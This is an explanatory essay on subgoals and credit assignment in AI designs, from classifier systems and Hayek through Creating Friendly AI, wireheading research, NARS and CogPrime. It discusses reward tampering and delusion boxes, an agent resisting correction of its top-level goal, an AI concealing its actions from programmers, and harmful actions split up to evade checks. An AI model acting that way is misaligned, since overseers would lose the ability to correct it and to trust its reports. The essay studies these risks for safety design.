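John Holland's bucket brigade, which he developed for "classifier systems" in the 1980s, works this way. A classifier system is a set of if–then rules that communicate by posting messages. Each rule has a balance called its strength. Rules whose conditions match a current message bid a fraction of their strength for the right to act, and a winner transfers its bid to the rule that posted the message. Rewards from the environment go to the rules active at that moment. Each time the chain runs again, some of the reward moves one rule further back until it reaches the first, so early rules can get credit without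 any rule representing the purpose of the whole chain.

Suppose a chain earns a reward of 100 each time it runs, and every rule bids a tenth of its strength. Each rule's strength levels off at 1,000, where it receives 100 per run and passes 100 back. But each unit of strength stays with a rule for an average of ten runs, so in a chain of 20 rules that start with no strength, the first rule's income takes about 190 runs to reach half its final level.

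Classifier systems also commonly tax their rules to weed out idle ones. With a tax of 1% of strength per run, each rule passes back only 10/11 of what it receives, so the first of the 20 rules ends up receiving 100/1.1^19, or about 16. These small losses add up and leave the early rules with little strength, and the chain breaks if the system replaces one of them.

Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg reported in *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* (1989) that long chains of rules were hard to form and maintain. Wilson had earlier proposed arranging rules in a hierarchy, so that credit passes along only short chains even when the whole sequence of actions is long.

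The bucket brigade would not give h59 credit for adding its name to another rule's conjecture, because a rule earns credit only by posting a message that another rule uses. A rule can still gain credit by posting a message that would have been posted without it. For example, if two rules post the same message and split 10 units of credit, the redundant rule gets 5 even though it added nothing.

Eric Baum designed a system called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, to close this kind of gap. Its agents are small programs, and only one of them owns the right to act at any time. The others bid for that right. The highest bidder pays the current owner, acts, keeps any reward, and then sells the right to the next winning bidder. Agents cannot create money, so new money enters only as reward from outside the system. Everything has an owner, so no agent can collect the proceeds of something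 it has not bought.

For example, four agents might earn a reward of 100 between them:

| Agent | Buys for | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 45 from B | 15 |
| B | 45 | 70 from C | 25 |
| C | 70 | 90 from D | 20 |
| D | 90 | 100 as reward | 10 |

The profits add up to 70, which is the reward minus the first purchase price. Each price in between is income for one agent and a cost for the next, so these prices cancel out. An agent profits by leaving the world in a state that the next agent will pay more for. To insert itself between B and C, an idle agent has to outbid C, so it pays at least 71. Because it has changed nothing, C still offers 70. The idle agent loses money every time and drops out of the system when it runs out.

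Hayek still needs a protected layer. Its agents can't change the code that runs the auction and keeps the accounts. If an agent could edit its own balance, it could repeat h59's trick. Payments between agents also don't protect the reward itself. If an agent found a way to trigger the reward without solving the problem, the auction would pay that agent and every agent that had helped it.

In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Baum reported that Hayek learned to solve problems of any size in a version of the blocks world when it received rewards for partial progress and had simple features to work with. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that their system, starting from random programs, learned to solve almost all random problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing learning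 methods managed at most 8. Solutions to 200-block problems run to hundreds of moves, so credit could reach the early moves of a long sequence. The system learned to unscramble only about half of a randomly scrambled Rubik's Cube.

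## Creating Friendly AI: a design with one top-level goal

Yudkowsky's 2001 book *Creating Friendly AI* proposes a design, without a working program, for an AI that can rewrite its own code and may become far more capable than people. The AI's one top-level goal is "Friendliness", which roughly means benefiting people and not harming them. A subgoal is worth only what the system currently predicts it will lead to. It doesn't build up a score, as Eurisko's heuristics did, or a balance, as Hayek's agents did.

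### Decisions, beliefs and one goal

Yudkowsky calls a goal system "cleanly causal" if a full description of it needs only decisions, top-level goals and beliefs. Such a system has no separate list of subgoals. For the hospital robot, the subgoal "charge the battery" would be the belief that charging makes a delivery more likely. If the robot stops believing this, it no longer has the subgoal.

A state that doesn't lead to Friendliness has no desirability, so Friendliness doesn't need to overrule the AI's other goals. Yudkowsky accepts that a real mind needs shortcuts that depart from this ideal, but he asks that the AI treat the ideal as correct and any departure from it as an error to repair.

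He also forbids programmers to turn one of their own subgoals into a top-level goal for the AI. Suppose they want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself. They could make self-improvement a second top-level goal and value it more highly than Friendliness. He would have them first ask why they want the AI to improve. If the reason is that a more capable Friendly AI could help more people later, they should give the AI that reason as a belief. Self-improvement then inherits high desirability from Friendliness, and the AI spends its time much as it would with two top-level goals. But the two designs can behave differently when the reason no longer holds. If the next upgrade would put people at risk, an AI with self-improvement as a subgoal of Friendliness will cancel it, while an AI with self-improvement as a top-level goal may go ahead.

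LessWrong's entry on subgoal stomps describes the same mistake in an office. A manager who wants better software pays staff a bonus for every bug they find and fix, so they produce many bugs that are easy to find and fix. The bonus rewards the subgoal of fixing bugs, regardless of whether the software improves.

### Vouching for a link

When a young AI can't see why a subgoal is useful, the programmers can tell it that the subgoal is useful. Yudkowsky calls such a statement an affirmation. The AI treats it as evidence, much as it would treat an instrument reading.

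In his example, the AI starts out only 10% confident that curiosity leads to discoveries. It also has a model of what the programmers are likely to say:

| | They say that it does | They say that it doesn't | They say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity leads to discoveries | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Curiosity doesn't lead to discoveries | 0.01% | 80% | 19.99% |

Out of 100,000 possible worlds, curiosity leads to discoveries in 10,000, and the programmers say so in 9,000 of them. It doesn't in the other 90,000, and the programmers wrongly say that it does in just 9. If the programmers tell the AI that curiosity leads to discoveries, the AI's confidence that it does rises from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%.

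The result depends mainly on the 0.01% chance the AI assigns to the programmers wrongly recommending curiosity. If that chance were 1%, their recommendation would raise the AI's confidence to only 91%, and if it were 10%, to only 50%. The programmers therefore lose influence if they exaggerate. If one in five of the statements they label "99% certain" turns out to be false, the AI will learn to treat that label as meaning 80%.

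This is somewhat circular, because the AI's trust in the programmers also rests on what they have told it. Yudkowsky replies that the AI can test their reliability by checking some of their claims. He concedes that if the AI had reason to think their statements were worthless, further statements might not change its mind. He intends the AI to rely on affirmations only temporarily, until it has confirmed each link from its own experience.

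### Lightning and the monitor

The system also needs a way to drop links that turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor. Its goal is a loud noise, which has a value of 100. During a thunderstorm, it detects that flashes of light come shortly before loud noises, and brighter flashes before louder ones. It can brighten the room a little by flashing the monitor, which has a value of -1.

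The AI is 80% confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, a flash has a 95% chance of producing a noise. Flashing the monitor is therefore worth 100 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 76, before costs. There is also a 1% chance of real lightning whatever the AI does, which raises this figure to 76.19 and makes doing nothing worth 0.95. After subtracting the value of doing nothing and the flash's cost of 1, the net worth of a flash is 76.19 − 0.95 − 1 = 74.24, so the AI flashes the monitor.

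No noise follows. Silence had a 5% chance if flashes cause noise, and was certain if they don't. Out of 100 possible worlds, flashes cause noise in 80, of which 4 are silent, and the other 20 are all silent. The AI's confidence that flashes cause noise therefore falls from 80% to 4/24, or about 17%.

| | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Net worth of another flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flash | 80% | 74.24 |
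| After one silent flash | 17% | 14.68 |
| After two silent flashes | 1% | −0.07 |

The AI stops after two attempts. The ordinary rule for updating beliefs lowers the value of flashing after each failure, so the AI needs no equivalent of pain or frustration. The second failure is only just enough to stop it, since another flash would be worthwhile at any confidence above about 1.06%. If the penalty for flashing were 0.5 instead of 1, the AI would try a third time.

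Yudkowsky compares this with a system in which desirability spreads by association and then persists. That system would come to treat flashes as desirable because they accompany thunder, and would show goal displacement by continuing to flash the monitor whether or not the flashes made any noise.

The comparison is a little unfair to association, because the trouble comes mostly from learned value that doesn't fade. A dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell will gradually stop if food no longer follows. Another advantage of the causal system is that it can use what it knows before it acts. If someone explained to it that lightning causes both the flash and the thunder, it would never need to try the monitor.

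### Curiosity without a drive

People often asked Yudkowsky whether an AI with one top-level goal would be too single-minded to be curious. It would miss a great deal if it explored only when it expected a particular discovery. He answers that, to be curious, the AI needs only a general belief that exploring without a particular aim sometimes leads to something valuable.

Early failures might seem likely to destroy this belief, as they did with the monitor. They do little damage if the belief includes how rarely exploration pays off. Suppose the programmers affirm, with 98% confidence, that curiosity produces a large discovery once in 1,000 tries. The odds in favour of this belief start at 49 to 1, and each failure multiplies them by 0.999:

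| Failures without a success | Confidence in the link |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 416 | 97% |
| 947 | 95% |
| 1,694 | 90% |
| 6,086 | 10% |
| 8,483 | 1% |

This persistence is reasonable. If curiosity leads to a discovery once in 1,000 tries on average, the chance of 1,694 failures in a row is 18%. The chance of 6,086 is only 0.2%, and by then the AI has largely lost confidence in curiosity. When it gives up depends on how much a discovery is worth relative to the effort of a try. If a discovery is worth 10,000 times that effort, exploring stops being worthwhile once the AI's confidence falls below 10%.

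But a false belief gets the same protection if it predicts that successes will be rare. The AI would drop a useless monitor after two tries, but it would keep a useless habit of exploring through thousands of tries. Programmers who vouch for a link of this kind also decide how much evidence the AI will need to correct them.

Yudkowsky makes the same argument in a later essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. An organism that cared only about reproducing would still eat if it knew that starving would prevent this. It would also investigate things without a specific reason if it knew that doing so tends to be useful.

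### How the design can fail

In Yudkowsky's best-known example of failure, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. If the AI took on the problem to help people, this is a subgoal stomp. The AI's predictive horizon was too short for it to predict that the plan would kill them.

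The AI can't examine every action in this much detail, so it needs a quick way to tell which ones deserve it. People easily see that dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window calls for more thought than opening a bottle of Coke, even before they look for anyone on the pavement. An AI might know all about gravity and human bodies and still drop the refrigerator if it set too short a horizon for considering the action's consequences. *Creating Friendly AI* suggests rough signals, such as the mass of material an action would affect.

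Yudkowsky also suggests checking in layers. While inventing a plan, the AI uses simple rules to look for local problems. Once it has settled on a plan, it uses a separate test to decide how wide its predictive horizon should be, then looks for harmful consequences within that horizon. Running this wider check on one plan instead of every alternative saves computing time. But he admits that checking for a danger afterwards only partly makes up for ignoring it while forming the plan.

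Subgoals can also become outdated because a change higher in the goal system takes time to reach them. Yudkowsky's main remedy is to check the whole chain, from the immediate subgoal up to the top-level goal, before any major action, so that the AI doesn't have to update every subgoal whenever something changes. Eurisko saved work in a similar way by re-examining only the task at the top of its agenda. The hospital robot's check would reveal that the patient has gone home if someone had recorded it, but otherwise the robot would find nothing wrong with the chain.

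Habits cause a similar problem. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer asks the AI for the time over eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening, and the AI gets into the habit of giving six as the hour. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "6:13". Yudkowsky chose a mistake no person would make so that readers wouldn't imagine the AI giving in to a human weakness.

To prevent such mistakes, the AI can record why it adopted each shortcut and cancel the shortcut when that reason no longer holds. It can also predict where context is likely to matter and quickly check its automatic responses. Yudkowsky expects the AI to want to make these checks, because a habit that ignores context makes its top-level goal harder to achieve. But he says it should always make decisions that change the goal system itself deliberately and with a very wide horizon, because acting on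 habit there could be catastrophic.

A harmful action can also escape notice if the AI carries it out in small pieces. Yudkowsky calls this "autonomic blindness". An AI would probably notice a decision to clear the fifth bit of every byte in its memory. It might not notice a million decisions that each did so in one 64-kilobyte block, because each would be too small to trigger a wider check. He suggests looking for unexpected patterns in a random sample of small decisions. A sample of one in 10,000 would include about 100 of the million. Another option is to send all real-world actions through a single point of inspection, although this could slow the AI down badly.

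None of these checks helps if the programmers install a subgoal as the top-level goal. For example, they might want the Riemann hypothesis settled for the sake of people, but give the AI only the goal of settling it. The AI could then correctly predict that its plan will kill everyone, and this wouldn't count against the plan. Yudkowsky argues that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to see that doing so isn't Friendly, but seeing this would stop the AI only if Friendliness were its goal.

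Yudkowsky also mentions wireheading. In a clean goal system, a subgoal's desirability is an estimate of where it leads, so raising the estimate has the same effect as raising a score. An AI with full access to its own code could change such an estimate directly, as could a part of the AI that behaved like Eurisko's h59.

In the monitor example, raising the AI's initial confidence from 80% to 99.99% would make it give up after five silent flashes instead of two. At exactly 100%, it would never give up, because no evidence can lower a certain belief. A part that restored the estimate after every failure would have the same effect. Checking the whole chain wouldn't catch either change, since the check would use the altered number. As in Eurisko, the remedy is a record that the part cannot edit.

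The AI as a whole has no reason to choose such a change. When the porter covers for the hospital robot, for example, charging raises the chance of a delivery worth 100 only from 85% to 90%. If charging subtracts 10 from that value, the robot can expect 85 without charging and 90 − 10 = 80 with it, so it does better not to charge. Erasing its knowledge of the porter would make charging look worthwhile, and the robot would then charge and do worse. It can predict this from what it knows now, so it doesn't erase the knowledge.

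### Rules that override the calculation

Some of Yudkowsky's remedies limit how far the AI trusts its own reasoning in a particular case. An "injunction" is a general rule that the AI follows even when its view of the situation suggests otherwise. People follow one when they leave for the airport half an hour early without expecting any particular delay. They usually waste the half hour, but occasionally it saves them the price of a ticket.

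An "ethical injunction" is a rule with no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason. The main example in *Creating Friendly AI* is that a young AI should never try to conceal its actions from its programmers. Suppose that hiding something gains 10 when the AI is right to do it and loses 1,000 when it is wrong. Concealment is then worthwhile only if the AI is right more than 99% of the time. A young AI's feeling of being right is much less reliable than that, so it does better to follow the rule every time.

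An injunction is still a subgoal, since its value comes from the trouble it prevents. This makes it hard to decide when the AI may drop it. A much more capable AI should be able to recognise when the injunction no longer applies, but a faulty young AI might mistakenly reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky suggests letting the AI ignore the injunction only once its intelligence is well above the human level. He thinks the AI would have no motive to overestimate its intelligence, though a person might. He also concedes that an AI that had stopped being Friendly might not care about injunctions.

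He expects programmers to get plenty of warning, because innocent mistakes should vastly outnumber dangerous ones and appear first. An AI can also put off a risky action for weeks or years until it understands the consequences better. But he describes a scenario in which neither is enough, because an early error damages the goal system while the AI is too immature to find the error but already able to hide it.

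### What the checks cost

Yudkowsky claims that a well-designed clean goal system would never be more than 1% slower than one that works by association. He presents this as a challenge to critics and gives no measurements.

Following one chain from bottom to top takes little computation, but a subgoal can serve several parent goals. Suppose there are 20 levels with two subgoals each, and each subgoal serves both of those on the level above. The network has only 78 links, but there are 524,288 routes from each bottom subgoal to the top-level goal. If the value of each state doesn't depend on how the AI reached it, the AI can store one value per state and needs to look at only the 78 links. If the route does matter, as it did with the goods lift, the AI may have to consider many of the routes separately.

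Checking known links also doesn't reveal side effects, such as the broken vial. The AI has to predict those, and the book suggests this could take a lot of computation. It says an AI running on 32 two-gigahertz processors could easily be several orders of magnitude worse than people at recognising dangerous actions.

A system that worked by association would need the same predictions to be equally safe, so the 1% comparison might still hold. But both systems would then need a lot of computation to be safe. If the check finds a broken link, the AI must also find a new plan, which can take a very long search.

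If keeping every subgoal up to date takes too much computing, Yudkowsky allows the AI to use approximations that leave some subgoals out of date, as long as the AI regards the resulting errors as malfunctions.

### Can a subgoal act on its own?

Some subgoals, such as surviving and becoming more capable, are useful for almost any top-level goal. Yudkowsky calls these "convergent" subgoals, and he rejects the fear that they might take over. Appearing in many goal systems gives a subgoal no extra power in any one of them. For example, an AI whose top-level goal was to shut itself down would not try to survive.

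He gives a similar answer to people who ask what would happen if the AI began to find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness. He thinks they are picturing a human mind, in which pleasure strengthens some thoughts until they crowd out others. In his design, success with curiosity might lead the AI to give it more computing power, but this feedback should not be able to change the top-level goal.

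This is true by definition in a clean goal system, where a subgoal is only a belief about what leads to what, and a belief alone can't produce a decision. How far it holds in a real machine depends on three assumptions.

In this design, one decision process chooses every action except habits and fast automatic responses. It compares the alternatives by how well they serve the top-level goal. Yudkowsky notes another exception in a footnote. If an AI achieves a goal that nothing can ever undo, every action is then worth zero, and the AI might do nothing, act at random, or keep pursuing an old subgoal that it has not yet cancelled. That subgoal would control the AI's behaviour only because no other goal competed with it.

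The design also requires its builders to ensure that no learning process can rewrite the top-level goal. Yudkowsky says that feedback should not be able to wipe out whole systems of thought, "as in a neural network". *Creating Friendly AI* doesn't show how to meet this requirement in a machine that learns by adjusting all its parts at once. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore objected to Yudkowsky's account of subgoals, although Goertzel's praise for the book appears on its opening pages.

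The third assumption is that the AI uses its current goals to judge the futures it predicts, including futures in which its goals have changed. Most of the theory of wireheading in planning agents depends on it.

### Wireheading in agents that plan

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make this number as large as possible, it can simply increase the number without playing chess. Some writers call such a faked reading "counterfeit utility". If its goal is instead to win games, changing the register doesn't help it reach that goal.

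*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, claims more broadly in its abstract that almost all self-improving systems will come to protect both their goals and their ways of measuring success. An agent that wants to win at chess will expect to win fewer games if it stops wanting to, so it will resist the change.

In the talk, Omohundro describes three exceptions. A goal might refer to its own stored description, so that the agent can achieve it only by changing that description. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. And an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal this to deter attackers. In all three cases, the agent judges the change by its current goals and approves. Yudkowsky's third assumption therefore doesn't guarantee that the top-level goal will stay the same.

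Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau reached a less comforting result for agents that want reward. As *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains, they imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations before it receives them. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the box can provide a constant reward of 1. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and let r be the average reward it could earn without using one. Then:

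worth of using the box ≥ P

worth of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

The agent therefore prefers the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If it could earn an average of r = 0.5 by honest work, it needs to be just over 67% sure that the box exists. Better prediction makes this problem worse, as it does for a robot that wants more scans. Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking knowledge would not consistently use the box, presumably because an agent learns very little from observations it has written for itself.

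This result conflicts with Omohundro's broad claim but fits his chess example, since a reward-seeking agent's goal is the reading itself. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes the same distinction between reinforcement learners, which may take control of their own reward, and agents that value states of the world.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the argument about current goals. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each possible history. The agent adds up the value of all future steps, giving less weight to later ones.

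In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that it earns 0.6 per step by playing and nothing if it stops, and that each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. A constant 0.6 then adds up to 6, and a constant 1 adds up to 10. What the agent does depends on how it evaluates the change:

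| How the agent judges the future | Worth of playing on | Worth of using the bug |
|---|---|---|
| By whichever utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| By its current one, assuming it will go on playing as before | 6 | 6 |
| By its current one, predicting that it will stop playing | 6 | 0 |

The first agent uses the bug. The second sees nothing to gain or lose, so it might use the bug by accident. Only the third has a reason to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent predicts the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. They prove this for agents that can make any modification at any time, so the result also covers agents that are less able to modify themselves.

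This supports the third of Yudkowsky's assumptions but doesn't settle the other two. The proof covers changes an agent chooses to make. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, because in their model a learning agent follows one fixed rule for turning its whole history into actions. They also assume a modification doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the world. In Eurisko, by contrast, h59 corrupted the records the program relied on.

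Even the third agent is safe only from changes to its goal. If a different bug let it set its reward to 1 at every step, it would use that bug, because its unaltered utility function values reward and would score the result at 10.

A goal that refers to the state of the world doesn't always close this gap. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows why with a utility function that values each state of the world by the reward the agent would see in it. A state in which the agent has fixed its own reading at 1 then gets the highest possible value. Similarly, the goal "the hospital's records show a delivery" describes a state of the world, but a false scan is enough to achieve it.

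Tomasik (2014) suggests that many agents may avoid wireheading because they either don't know how to do it or are clever enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. He calls the argument speculative. It still leaves a risk from agents in between, which can work out how to wirehead but can't yet predict what it would do.

### When the top-level goal is wrong

An agent that protects its current goal also protects any mistake in it. If the designers of the hospital robot had made "the records show a delivery" its top-level goal, the robot would have a reason to resist their attempts to correct that goal. Yudkowsky saw this problem in 2001 and listed preserving the current top-level goal among the convergent subgoals that a Friendly AI should avoid.

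His solution was to make the content of the top-level goal uncertain. The AI would treat the programmers' description of Friendliness as evidence about what Friendliness is, just as it treats their statements about curiosity. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of the book, any change to goals that are correct by definition conflicts with those goals. An AI that treats its goals as hypotheses can instead accept a correction as new information.

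This protection also depends on the programmers getting the AI to believe from the start that their corrections are good evidence about Friendliness, because it can't learn this from the corrections alone. Yudkowsky accepts that some of this circularity may be unavoidable. He hopes an AI that starts out wanting to be Friendly could correct any number of smaller errors.

Yudkowsky later changed his view of what the top-level goal should contain. *Creating Friendly AI* assumed a version of Friendliness based on respecting each person's wishes. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He kept the distinction between means and ends, and in his 2007 essay on terminal values he still treated means as valuable only for their predicted consequences.

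## NARS, CogPrime and the case for letting subgoals become independent

In Yudkowsky's design, a subgoal that persists after the reason for it is gone is a malfunction. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks that every intelligent system will have such subgoals and that many of them are useful. In his reasoning program NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a goal derived from another goal competes for attention independently of it. In CogPrime, a design by Ben Goertzel and colleagues, subgoals are more dependent because they get their resources from the goals above them.

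### How NARS derives a goal

Wang built NARS on the assumption that a system never has enough knowledge or computing time, so new evidence can overturn any of its beliefs. Each belief has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which is w/(w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence. Confidence is 0.9 after nine observations and never reaches 1.

A goal has the same two numbers, which make up its desire-value. For the hospital robot, the desire-value of "battery charged" would measure the evidence that charging leads to the robot's overall desired state.

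*Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) describes how NARS works on a goal. NARS first checks whether the goal already holds. If not, it looks for an operation that would achieve the goal directly. Failing that, it uses its beliefs to find other states that would lead to the goal, and adjusts their desire-values rather than pursuing them immediately. If a state's desire-value is high enough and NARS believes it can achieve the state, the state becomes a goal that NARS pursues alongside the original one.

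Suppose the robot's goal of delivering insulin has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and its belief that charging leads to a delivery has 0.9 for both. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, notes that Wang's book on the logic doesn't specify a formula for passing desire-value from one goal to another, and recommends the formula NARS already uses for deduction:

frequency = f₁ × f₂

confidence = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

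Charging then has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.73. To decide whether to act, NARS combines the two numbers:

expectation = confidence × (frequency − 0.5) + 0.5

The result is 0.79. If the robot's threshold for acting is 0.8, the delivery alone isn't enough to make it charge. But suppose the ward also asks for clean linen, and this errand provides an equal amount of separate evidence in favour of charging:

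| Event | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation | Charging is an active goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ward asks for insulin | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.79 | No |
| The ward also asks for linen | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Yes |
| The ward cancels both errands | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Three observations count against charging | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.57 | No |

In the third row, NARS departs from a strict chain. In Yudkowsky's design, charging would lose its value once both errands were cancelled. NARS has merged the evidence from the two errands into one desire-value, and cancelling them doesn't remove that evidence. The robot stops wanting to charge only when it gets direct evidence against charging.

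The example leaves out the effect of time. NARS also gives each goal a priority, which determines how often it works on that goal. Priorities fade, and NARS deletes the lowest-priority goals when it runs short of storage. An unneeded goal to charge would therefore disappear eventually, but a goal to deliver insulin could disappear first, even if it was still needed. Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, point out that users can prevent this by entering the original goals again from time to time. That would restore the delivery goal, but it wouldn't remove a subgoal that had come to interfere with delivery.

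### Why Wang accepts this

Wang argues that a system with limited resources can't keep a complete record of where its goals came from. He also sees an advantage in keeping a derived goal after its parent goal is gone, because it may serve other goals now or later. For example, a robot that keeps its battery charged after finishing one errand will usually need that charge for the next.

He compares this with the "functional autonomy" of motives, the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1937 term for when something a person first does as a means becomes an end. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives art, music and games as examples, along with people who excel in their field because they enjoy the work itself. It calls it "goal alienation" when achieving the derived goal no longer helps the original one, or even prevents it. This is goal displacement, and Wang accepts that it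 can turn benign original goals into harmful behaviour. He therefore puts much of the responsibility on a system's education. He would also let an AI form a goal such as acquiring resources, which almost any system might derive, and rely on its other goals to keep that one from becoming dominant.

His argument combines two problems. Because knowledge is limited, a system will sometimes adopt a subgoal that turns out to harm the goal it was meant to serve. A strict chain has the same problem, however, and limited knowledge doesn't explain why a system should keep the subgoal after discovering the harm. The case for keeping it depends on limited memory and on the subgoal's possible future uses.

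The memory argument is weaker than it looks. A system with 1,000 goals, each serving three others, has only 3,000 links to store. It also doesn't need to re-examine every link if it checks the relevant ones before acting, as in *Creating Friendly AI*. Hahm and colleagues mention that NARS itself keeps a limited record of where a derived goal came from.

In a LessWrong discussion of Wang's paper, one reader asked whether Wang thought inconsistent subgoals were unavoidable or desirable. Wang seems to think both. He says that a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with the original ones would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer. But a strict chain of subgoals doesn't need proof at each link. Yudkowsky's AI with the monitor acted on a link it was only 80% sure of.

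Yudkowsky had noticed a different weakness in the strict design. In *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000), he pointed out that most everyday tasks are the same whatever the top-level goal is. A friendly AI and a hostile one, for example, would play chess in the same way. An AI would therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals, even though they had no independent value, and very little about Friendliness, which would stay "crystalline and brittle".

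### How CogPrime funds its subgoals

Goertzel and colleagues designed CogPrime to run on OpenCog, an open-source AI framework. It has several top-level goals, called "ubergoals", rather than one. It stores practical knowledge in links of this form:

context and procedure → goal, with a probability

For the hospital robot, a link might record that if the battery is low (the context), driving to the charging dock (the procedure) leads to a delivery (the goal) with probability 0.9. The same procedure can have a different probability in another context, so CogPrime could treat the goods lift's closed storeroom door as a separate context.

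CogPrime uses an internal currency to decide which goals and procedures get computing time. The currency passes down from goals, whereas in Holland's and Baum's systems it passed back from rewards. Subgoals that should help an ubergoal receive promises of currency from it and pass promises on to procedures, which receive the currency when they run.

Suppose an ubergoal of helping patients promises 60 units to the insulin delivery and 40 to the linen, and each errand promises half of its share to charging. Charging is then promised 30 + 20 = 50 units. If the patient goes home and the ubergoal stops promising units to the delivery, charging is left with 20. Charging's total falls when one of the reasons for it lapses, unlike the merged desire-value in NARS. The method still depends on accurate links, since an ubergoal will keep promising units to a useless subgoal as long as the system believes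 that the subgoal helps.

### Goertzel and Yudkowsky on goal stability

Making subgoals depend on top-level goals for resources doesn't protect the top-level goals themselves. *Novamente goal system*, a post on the SL4 mailing list about Goertzel's earlier AI project, describes a way to approximate Yudkowsky's hierarchy. Designers would constantly feed activation to a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to represent its other goals as subgoals of it. A major weakness, according to the post, is that the Friendliness goal might not stay stable when the system modifies itself.

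Goertzel raised this doubt on the same list in 2002. He compared a self-modifying AI to the weather. People had made plausible arguments about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known, and even then nobody could predict in detail how a given system would behave. He expected the real study of goal stability to begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

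Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: supergoal stability*, replied that weather is a poor comparison because a mind makes choices. He argued that anyone who pictures an AI's self-improvement as random drift will overlook the forces that counteract drift, and so won't be able to build them in. He added that comparisons with people or tools are also misleading, because they assume behaviour that the designers would have to create.

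Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI's top-level goal would survive many changes to the AI. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes. If the AI finds and repairs 99% of these errors, the chance rises to 99%. Yudkowsky explains why an AI would want to make the repairs, but he doesn't show that it could find the errors, especially if one of them damaged the part that looks for errors. Goertzel gave no reason to think that the error rate would be high.

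*Re: FAI and SSSM*, a later message on the list, argues that a system able to predict how a change would affect its values would avoid harmful changes. The argument is close to a result Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016, but it covers only changes whose effects the system predicts correctly.

Goertzel (2008) returned to the problem in a paper on goal drift, and warned readers that its mathematics expressed speculative ideas and proved nothing. In *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), he proposed what he called a Simple Optimization Machine, or SOMA. It would have two objectives:

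1. Achieve a given goal while obeying a set of constraints.
2. Make it as simple as possible to estimate how well the system will do this.

Designers would choose the weight of each objective. They could also set a minimum level of simplicity, such as an estimate that a well-educated person could follow. The system would then have a reason to reject a change to its own code that made its future behaviour hard to predict, even if the change looked useful.

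Goertzel was aiming for predictability, while Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep its goal. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted a proof about the AI's reasoning, showing that it tries to maximise a certain goal given its beliefs and preserves this property whenever it modifies itself. Goertzel answered that such a proof wouldn't guarantee good results in the world. In his example, aliens destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000, so an AI with perfectly stable goals could still cause disaster.

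SOMA also has a gap. Goertzel says the system would modify both itself and its world to make its success easier to demonstrate. A hospital robot could make deliveries more predictable by locking everyone else out of the corridors, and the second objective would favour this unless the goal or the constraints ruled it out.

### Many weak constraints

Richard Loosemore objected to the goal chain itself. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he criticised stories in which a superintelligent AI is told to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs. The AI in these stories has a stack of goals with a sentence at the top. It carries out a plan derived from that sentence, although it knows that people are begging it to stop and that the plan contradicts everything they mean by "happy". Loosemore argued that a system which trusted its own derivations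 this much would make absurd mistakes everywhere and be too unreliable to become superintelligent.

In a later discussion he gave the example of a gardening AI that has to pick strawberries. Its planner concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The AI can predict that only charcoal will reach the kitchen, but its design forces it to go ahead.

He preferred a system in which a huge number of weak constraints act together, so that no single statement or faulty step can determine the plan. If 101 independent constraints each favour the better of two plans 60% of the time, a majority of them will favour it about 98% of the time. Adding more constraints won't help if they all come from the same misleading experience, because their errors won't be independent.

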